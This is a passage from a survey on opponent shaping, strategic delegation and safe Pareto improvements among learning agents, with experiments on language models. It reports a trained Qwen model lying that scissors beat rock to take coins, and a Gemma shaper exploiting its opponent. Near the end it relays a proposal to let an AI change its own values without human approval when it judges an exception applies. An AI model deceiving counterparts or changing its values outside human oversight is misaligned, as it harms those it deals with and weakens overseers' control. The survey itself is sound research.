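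Cooperation becomes possible when the game repeats and agents can respond to earlier moves. Suppose the first agent cooperates with probability r if the other has just cooperated, and otherwise defects. The second cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game, their average rewards are

V¹ = 1 + 4q − rq − rq² and V² = 1 − q + 4rq − rq².

At r = q = 0.5, the second agent gains by cooperating more often. But the ordinary gradient for r is −0.75, because returning a favour lowers the first agent's payoff in that round. An ordinary learner therefore lowers r, and if r falls below about one third while q is still 0.5, the second agent starts learning to defect. LOLA's extra term is η × 3 × 3 = 9η, where the first 3 is what the first agent gains per unit of q and the second 3 is how much the second agent's gradient changes per unit of r. If η exceeds about 0.083, the LOLA agent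 raises r instead.

### Tit-for-tat between selfish learners

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in repeated matching pennies and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A policy in the prisoner's dilemma consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The table gives the results of 50 training runs per method.

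| Method | Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma | Reward per round | Equilibrium play in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary learners, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% |

Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. The rewards are clearer evidence than the tit-for-tat percentages that LOLA changed the outcome. The 20.8% for ordinary learners cannot mean that a fifth of their runs ended in cooperation, because the average reward would then have been about −1.8.

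Foerster and colleagues also asked whether a selfish agent should adopt LOLA. Against an ordinary learner, switching to LOLA raised an agent's reward from −1.99 to −1.28. Against a LOLA agent, it raised the reward from −1.54 to −1.04. An agent that assumed its opponent used LOLA got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, which is worse than the −1.04 from LOLA itself. This comparison covers only three learning rules in one game.

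In Coins, LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters learned to take coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had to infer each other's policies from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

### Wrong assumptions and high costs

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, so this assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents learn together. *COLA* (2022) reports that earlier researchers called their behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without being shaped itself. It also reports that LOLA can move agents away from a stable equilibrium.

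For example, suppose two agents control x and y respectively, starting from equal values, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Ordinary learners settle where x + y = 1, and each has a loss of 0. A LOLA agent increases its own number because its update accounts for the other agent reducing its number in response. When both agents use LOLA with η = 0.1, they settle where x + y = 1.25, and each has a loss of about 0.31.

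COLA is designed to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Stable opponent shaping mixes LOLA with a more stable variant that looks ahead at the other agent's step. According to *LOQA* (2024), this combination has strong convergence guarantees.

LOLA also looks only one step ahead and needs to know how the other agent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, add that its estimates of second derivatives are very noisy. Piche and colleagues object that its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which would rule it out for language models. This is true if a program builds the whole matrix ∇₁∇₂V², but the update needs only the product of this matrix with a vector, which takes far less computation. The noise and the need for the other agent's parameters are harder to avoid.

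An alternative, M-FOS (2022), treats the other agent's learning as part of the environment. Each episode of the outer problem contains many episodes of the game, and the other agent updates its policy after each game episode. The shaping agent maximises its total reward over the whole series, so it needs no derivative of the other agent's update and can plan for longer-term effects than LOLA does. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that M-FOS outperformed LOLA-based agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though LOLA has an advantage over ordinary learners.

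M-FOS uses one agent to play and another to direct it, which makes it hard to scale. A later method, SHAPER, combines them in a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives a policy gradient for this kind of problem that is unbiased and avoids higher derivatives.

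Advantage Alignment keeps the shaping inside the loss but makes it much cheaper. It assumes that the other agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is that agent's own action value. The weight on the first agent's action at step t in the policy-gradient loss is then

A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σ γ^{t−k}A¹ₖ,

where A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the first agent and 4 for the second, and that βγ = 1. If the sum is 0.5, because recent play has gone well for the first agent, the weight is −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1 and cooperation becomes more likely. If the sum is −0.5, the weight is −3 and cooperation becomes less likely. The loss thus encourages the agent to return favours and punish harm.

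### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted M-FOS to a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Two copies of the model played simple games in blocks of five 20-round episodes. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after each block and saw a running count of past results. The table gives average rewards per round.

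| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then reduced it almost to zero. The opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so learning left it worse off than that fixed policy would have. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past play did not produce these effects.

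In the stag hunt, where both players want the same outcome, the shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag, while 90% of the pairs without a shaper ended up hunting hares. Shaping can therefore produce cooperation or exploitation, depending on the shaper's reward and the game. Each of these games has two moves, and the models could not talk to each other.

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and let the models talk in one game, Trust-and-Split. Two players divide coins after each draws a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to receive. Their combined score is highest if they tell the truth about their hands and give the coins to the player with the winning hand.

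Models that Piche and colleagues trained only on their own reward reported their hands honestly, then asked for all the coins anyway. One such model, trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and its opponent yielded. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models trained with Advantage Alignment scored 2.96 per round, close to the score of 3 for full cooperation. Models trained without the alignment term scored 1.0.

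The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training requires the other agent's advantages, though the trained model does not need them. Agents with different owners would have to share or estimate these advantages.

### Cooperation without a special loss

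In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that a varied set of opponents can replace the extra term. Their agents are small sequence models that see the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed opponent with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody tells the agent which kind of opponent it faces, so it must work this out during the game and adapt.

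Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, whether they used ordinary A2C or a new method that plans with a learned model of the game. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents or told the agents whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues explain this with a series of further experiments:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed opponents learned to identify each one and switch to the best response within a game.
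2. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that agent learned to extort it, meaning that it made cooperation worthwhile for the other agent while taking the larger share of the reward.
3. Two extorting agents trained against each other each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated.

An opponent can therefore shape an agent that adapts within a game, and can learn to do so through ordinary updates between games. Each of these results comes from ten runs in one two-player game. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale to language models, which also adapt to what they read and train on varied data, but they did not test this. Varied opponents alone may not prevent greedy play. Piche and colleagues also trained their models against older versions of those models, and every run without the alignment term still ended in greedy play.

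### What the learners should aim at

These methods are hard to rank because they have different goals. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2007), Shoham, Powers and Grenager argued that researchers had been mixing up several questions, and they doubted that convergence to an equilibrium was the right test for all of them. Some researchers wanted to compute equilibria, some to describe how people learn, and some to find learning rules that no agent would want to abandon. Others wanted to design a team, or a single agent that earns a high reward among other learners.

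Equilibrium is a weak goal for an agent whose opponent is not playing an equilibrium policy. If the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time, the player who wants the coins to match can earn an average of 0.4 per round by always showing heads, while the equilibrium policy earns an average of 0. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection and tit-for-tat are both equilibria, so agents that are guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium may or may not cooperate.

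Agents may approach an equilibrium even if each only tries to respond well to the others. Ng and colleagues describe a classical result that play in a repeated game comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every agent keeps beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. The beliefs must give some probability to every strategy the others might use, which is hard to ensure when the others are complicated learners too.

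A designer who owns one agent will usually care most about its reward against the opponents it is likely to meet, and the measured reward depends on which opponents the designer includes. In a tournament against learning algorithms from the literature, LOLA earned the highest reward in the prisoner's dilemma but was near the middle in matching pennies. Testing only against fixed opponents would also miss the danger seen in Gemma's losses, that an agent which keeps learning can be led into a worse policy.

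A designer who owns all the agents can pursue joint welfare directly by training each one on the sum of their rewards. Shaping cannot always replace this training, because LOLA's extra term can be zero, as in the game by Gemp and colleagues where both agents choose 0 and lose 10. But an agent trained for joint welfare does badly when its opponent has a different goal, as the results from Trust-and-Split show.

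| Training of the agent | Reward against a copy of itself | Reward against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own reward, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The sum is clearly the best of these choices for a designer who controls both players, but it is risky for one who controls only one, because a greedy opponent earns slightly more against an agent trained on the sum than a cooperative opponent would. Advantage Alignment gives up about 8 points against a copy of itself, but against a greedy agent it scores only 1.3 points less than another greedy agent would.

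Piche and colleagues also froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a new, selfish agent against it. The new agent could not exploit the frozen agent and learned to cooperate. For an agent that will meet other learners, this test is more demanding than playing against copies of itself, but it covers only opponents that learn the way the new agent did.

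## Choosing a reward when other designers respond

The frozen agent in Piche and colleagues' last experiment changed what a selfish newcomer learned. A designer can also try to influence other agents through the choice of training reward. If other designers' agents respond to an agent's goal, training it on a goal other than the one it is evaluated on can improve its evaluation score, even if the agent is unbounded. Economists call this strategic delegation. Sorg's argument that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward does not apply here because it assumes a fixed environment.

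### Two owners and their managers

*Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) study firms whose owners hire managers. Suppose two firms make the same product. The price is *a* minus their total output, and each unit costs *c* to make. The owners care only about profit but can pay their managers based on something else. Both managers see both contracts, then choose their outputs at the same time.

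The sums are easier with output and price in units of a − c and profit in units of (a − c)². The first firm's profit is then (1 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs. If its manager maximises profit plus a bonus of t₁ per unit sold, the manager's best output is

q₁ = (1 + t₁ − q₂)/2.

The second manager's best output has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (1 + 2t₁ − t₂)/3, and a profit for the first owner of V₁ = (1 − t₁ − t₂)(1 + 2t₁ − t₂)/9.

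Without bonuses, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If only the first owner can offer a bonus, V₁ is (1 − t₁)(1 + 2t₁)/9, which is highest at t₁ = 1/4. If both can, the first owner's best bonus is (1 − t₂)/4 and the second's is (1 − t₁)/4, so both settle on 1/5.

| Who offers a bonus | Bonuses | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 0 and 0 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/9 and 1/9 |
| Only the first | 1/4 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/8 and 1/16 |
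| Both owners | 1/5 and 1/5 | 2/5 and 2/5 | 2/25 and 2/25 |

A small bonus t makes the first manager produce 2t/3 more and the second t/3 less. The first manager's own change hardly affects profit, because that manager was already producing the most profitable amount given the rival's output. The rival's cut by itself raises the price by t/3, and the first owner sells about 1/3 of a unit, so the owner gains about t/9. A more skilful manager paid for profit alone could not get this gain. The rival knows that such a manager would respond to a rival output of 1/4 by producing only 3/8, so the rival has no reason to cut its output that far.

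Each owner's choice is sound given the other's, yet both earn 0.08 instead of 0.11. If the only options were no bonus and a bonus of 1/5, the owners would be in a prisoner's dilemma. In units of 1/225, each would earn 25 if neither offered the bonus and 18 if both did. If only one did, that owner would earn 28 and the other 16. But customers benefit, because total output rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and the price falls.

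Delegation can also help the designers. Fershtman and Judd considered firms that sell slightly different products and compete on price, and found that owners pay their managers to sell less. Suppose production is free and each firm sells 10 − 2 × its own price + the other's price. Managers paid for profit set a price of 3.33, and each firm earns 22.2. If both owners can choose their managers' incentives, each charges the manager about 0.45 per unit sold. Prices rise to 3.64 and each firm earns 23.1. Both firms gain because a manager who wants a higher price leads the rival to raise its price too, whereas the rival would respond to a manager who wants higher output by cutting its own.

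### Goals that rivals cannot see

The bonus works only if the rival manager knows about it. Suppose the first owner announces a bonus of 1/4 and then secretly cancels it. The rival still produces 1/4, the first manager produces 3/8, and the first owner earns 9/64 (about 0.141) instead of 0.125. A rival who knows that the owner can do this will ignore the announcement. With secret contracts, the rival's output cannot depend on the actual bonus, so each owner does best by paying their manager for profit alone, and both owners earn 1/9 again.

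Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examined secret contracts more generally. Such contracts often commit an owner to nothing, but they can have some effect if the owner has another reason to depart from the plain goal, such as sharing risk with the manager. Bagwell showed in 1995 that if there is even a slight chance of misreading a visible commitment, the advantage of moving first disappears from every equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A rival who is sure of the bonus will dismiss a surprising report as an error, so the owner can again cancel the bonus without the rival reacting. Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that there is also an equilibrium with some randomness, whose result approaches that of full commitment as errors become rare.

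Visibility matters just as much when a designer wants to cooperate. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if goals are visible, a designer risks little by giving an agent a strong sense of guilt, because the agent will still defect against a selfish opponent. But if a rival can disguise a selfish agent as a guilty one, the guilty agent gets 0 and the rival gets 5.

Learners that meet repeatedly can adapt to each other's behaviour without reading each other's contracts. If the second firm's agent keeps adjusting to the first firm's output, a bonus of 1/4 will eventually bring the second firm's output down to 1/4, even if nobody announces the bonus. Cancelling the bonus then earns the first owner 0.141 for a while, but this falls to 0.111 as the second agent adapts again, less than the owner was earning with the bonus. The owner therefore has to keep the reward fixed long enough for the rival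 to adapt, and forgo the short-term gain from changing it.

For a single important encounter, the rival needs some other evidence. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify. They would have to signal their goals through their actions, or perhaps use cryptographic proofs that reveal the goal but not how the agent will respond to a threat. Publishing the program may not be enough either, because someone still has to verify that a robot whose program outputs "cooperate" will press the matching button. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that require less trust beforehand, because the other players can detect a broken promise from how the game was played.

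### Making conflict less costly

If designers can make binding, visible commitments, they can also change their agents' goals for everyone's benefit. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. One appoints Alice as its representative and the other appoints Bob, and each trusts its representative's judgement more than its own. Unlike most economic work on delegation, the example assumes the representatives have no interests of their own.

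Each representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. A country without an army loses 5 to a country with one, so both representatives will arm whatever else they do. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each country loses 3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 1. The countries don't know which of these results to expect.

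The proposed remedy is to bar both representatives from raising an army, but reward them as if conflicting demands still led to war.

| Choices | Value to the countries with armies | Reward to the representatives without armies | Value to the countries without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
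| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choices and rewards as before, so they should behave the same way. Both countries therefore do at least as well as they would have with armies, and each does better by 4 if there would have been a war. They can know this without knowing how likely each representative is to demand the desert. For instance, if each demands it with probability 1/4, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average result rises from 0.75 to 1.

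The false reward of −3 is essential. If the countries banned armies but rewarded the representatives with the true value of 1 for a clash, demanding would always be the better choice, and both countries would get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other country has given its representative the same ones. Otherwise, one country could keep its army and take 5 from the other.

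Oesterheld and Conitzer call a new game a safe Pareto improvement on the original if every designer is certain to do at least as well in it. Their guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions from the game does not change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and zero point of each player's rewards.

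Both assumptions seem reasonable for ideal players, but reinforcement learners may violate them. Shifting every reward can change how a Q-learner explores, and an entropy bonus has a different effect when rewards are larger. An action that an agent eventually rejects can also affect what it learns early in training, as the reset button did for Metoyer's agents. Two pairs of learners might therefore reach different equilibria in games that the assumptions treat as equivalent, and the guarantee would not hold.

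Sometimes one designer can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first player's robot has an incentive to steal a shared resource, so the second player's robot guards the resource closely, which slows both robots down. The first player can forbid its robot to steal and adjust the robot's rewards so that the choice between two projects looks the same as before. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and both players do better.

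The construction needs a harmless substitute for the conflict, and Chicken has no spare actions that could serve as one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore lets the players commit to payments as well. In its version of the game, a player who drives straight while the other swerves gets 6 if first and 5 if second, and the one who swerves gets 1. The agents play a symbolic round whose result determines what the players then do. For example, if the first agent swerves and the second drives straight, then in the real game the first player drives straight, the second swerves, and the first pays the second 4. The players end up with 2 and 5, instead of the 1 and 5 they would get if they played the symbolic result for real.

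The improvement is modest because, to keep the agents' incentives the same, a symbolic crash must still give the first player a loss of 6 and the second a loss of 9, compared with 9 each before. If the first player's best result were 5 instead of 6, the game would be symmetric, and payments between the players could not produce any safe improvement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and calculated which had safe improvements. Payments made the improvements substantially more frequent and larger than earlier methods did. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because they could divide the gains in more ways. No agents played or learned these games, and random payoffs may not resemble those of real conflicts.

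### Objectives for agents that will meet others

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, show that agents can reach a bad outcome even when each has nearly the right objective. In their example, two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their part of a service. The service is only as good as the worse part, and people care only about this overall quality. Each agent's reward is the overall quality, plus 4 if its own part is worse or 2 if the parts are equal. If both start at 7, one agent can raise its reward from 9 to 10 by dropping to 6. The other then gains by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0. With 700 quality levels, the extra 4 would be less than 1% of the range, but the only equilibrium would still be 0.

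Most of Conitzer and Oesterheld's suggestions change what the agents can do or know rather than their objectives, and none is a method for choosing better objectives. For example, suppose two charitable funds each have $10,000, and each values a dollar spent on the climate by either fund at 2 and a dollar spent on its own town at 3. Each gets 30,000 if both spend on their own towns and 40,000 if both spend on the climate, but a fund that spends on its town while the other spends on the climate gets 50,000. The funds could submit programs that read each other's code and support the climate only if the two programs are identical. This makes cooperation an equilibrium, but any small difference in the code would end it. Other programs tolerate differences by simulating the opponent or proving what it will do.

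Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, considers the choice of objectives. The designers could agree on a single welfare function for all the agents to maximise, with punishment for any agent caught deviating. But different functions favour different designers, so designers who cannot agree on how to divide the gains may not be able to agree on a function either. Suppose two designers get 1 each without an agreement, and can choose between 3 each and a split of 6 and 1.5. Maximising the sum of their results selects the uneven split, with a total of 7.5 against 6. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement, which selects 3 each, with a product of 4 against 2.5.

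The other option is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a designer gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the designer values. In Clifton's example, if the target gives in to a threat, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The target then appoints an agent that cares just as much about something worthless to the target. If this agent refuses, the threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2 by carrying out the threat, which makes the surrogate goal a slightly better thing to threaten. The agent counts a loss of 10, but the target loses nothing. The target still loses 5 if the agent gives in, so the surrogate goal protects against threats that someone carries out but not against extortion.

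This works only if the agent is as likely to give in as its designer would have been. If it gave in less often, threateners would have reason to go back to threatening the real goal, and if it gave in more often, it would attract more threats. Clifton also asks how a learner could adopt such a goal in practice, and whether it would then adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, and so on, giving up more resources each time.

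A later agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk examines when each designer would want to take part in a safe improvement. One worry is that an agent will demand more once it knows that conflict does little harm. In the desert example, representatives who knew that a clash was really worth 1 would always demand. The center considers two conditions that would rule this out. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. Foreknowledge independence requires the agent to make the same demand as it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% with that foreknowledge, meets only the first condition. If the second is necessary, designers may have to settle surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments.

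The center also credits Oesterheld with pointing out a gap in the argument for safe improvements. An instruction that is better than the default may still be worse than some alternative. For example, a country that expects the other to back down might prefer to give a public, irrevocable order to demand the desert. According to the center, a 2025 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé gives conditions under which each player would choose to join a safe improvement. These include assumptions about how opponents who refuse will behave, and a requirement that players can verify how each other's programs would have responded to other commitments.

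The center also warns developers against a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval, because the rule could prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when it cannot reach anyone. It suggests an exception for that case, but the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, and an agent with the wrong goals might misuse it.

### Two reasons for a different reward

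A designer might change an agent's reward to make up for the agent's limits or to influence other agents. These two reasons are easy to confuse because in both cases the designer trains the agent on something other than the evaluation.

| | To make up for the agent's limits | To influence other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the gain | The agent acts better | Other agents act differently |
| If the agent becomes more capable | The gain tends to shrink | The gain can remain |
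| If the reward is secret | The gain is the same | The gain usually disappears, unless others learn from behaviour |
| If other designers do the same | No effect in a fixed environment | Everyone may lose, or everyone may gain |

A designer can tell the two apart by testing the new reward against opponents that cannot adapt. In the two-firm example, a bonus of 1/4 raises the first owner's profit from 0.111 to 0.125 if the rival adjusts its output. If the rival's output stays at 1/3, the same bonus lowers the profit to 0.095. A reward that corrects a weakness in the agent should help whether or not the opponents adapt.

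The evidence for the first reason includes experiments with many agents, such as Sorg's foraging birds and the Othello players. The second reason rests mainly on theory. The result for the firms' profits depends on the assumption that both managers find the equilibrium, and the guarantee for the two countries depends on assumptions about how their representatives play. The experiments with trained agents support only parts of the argument. The learners that LOLA and M-FOS shaped responded to how another agent behaved, but the designers changed the learning method and not the reward.

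Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms usually arrive at mutual defection in experiments, even in games where the programs can read each other and cooperation is an equilibrium. Learners may therefore fail to use information about each other's goals well even when those goals are visible. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements. Its researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even with substantial background material.
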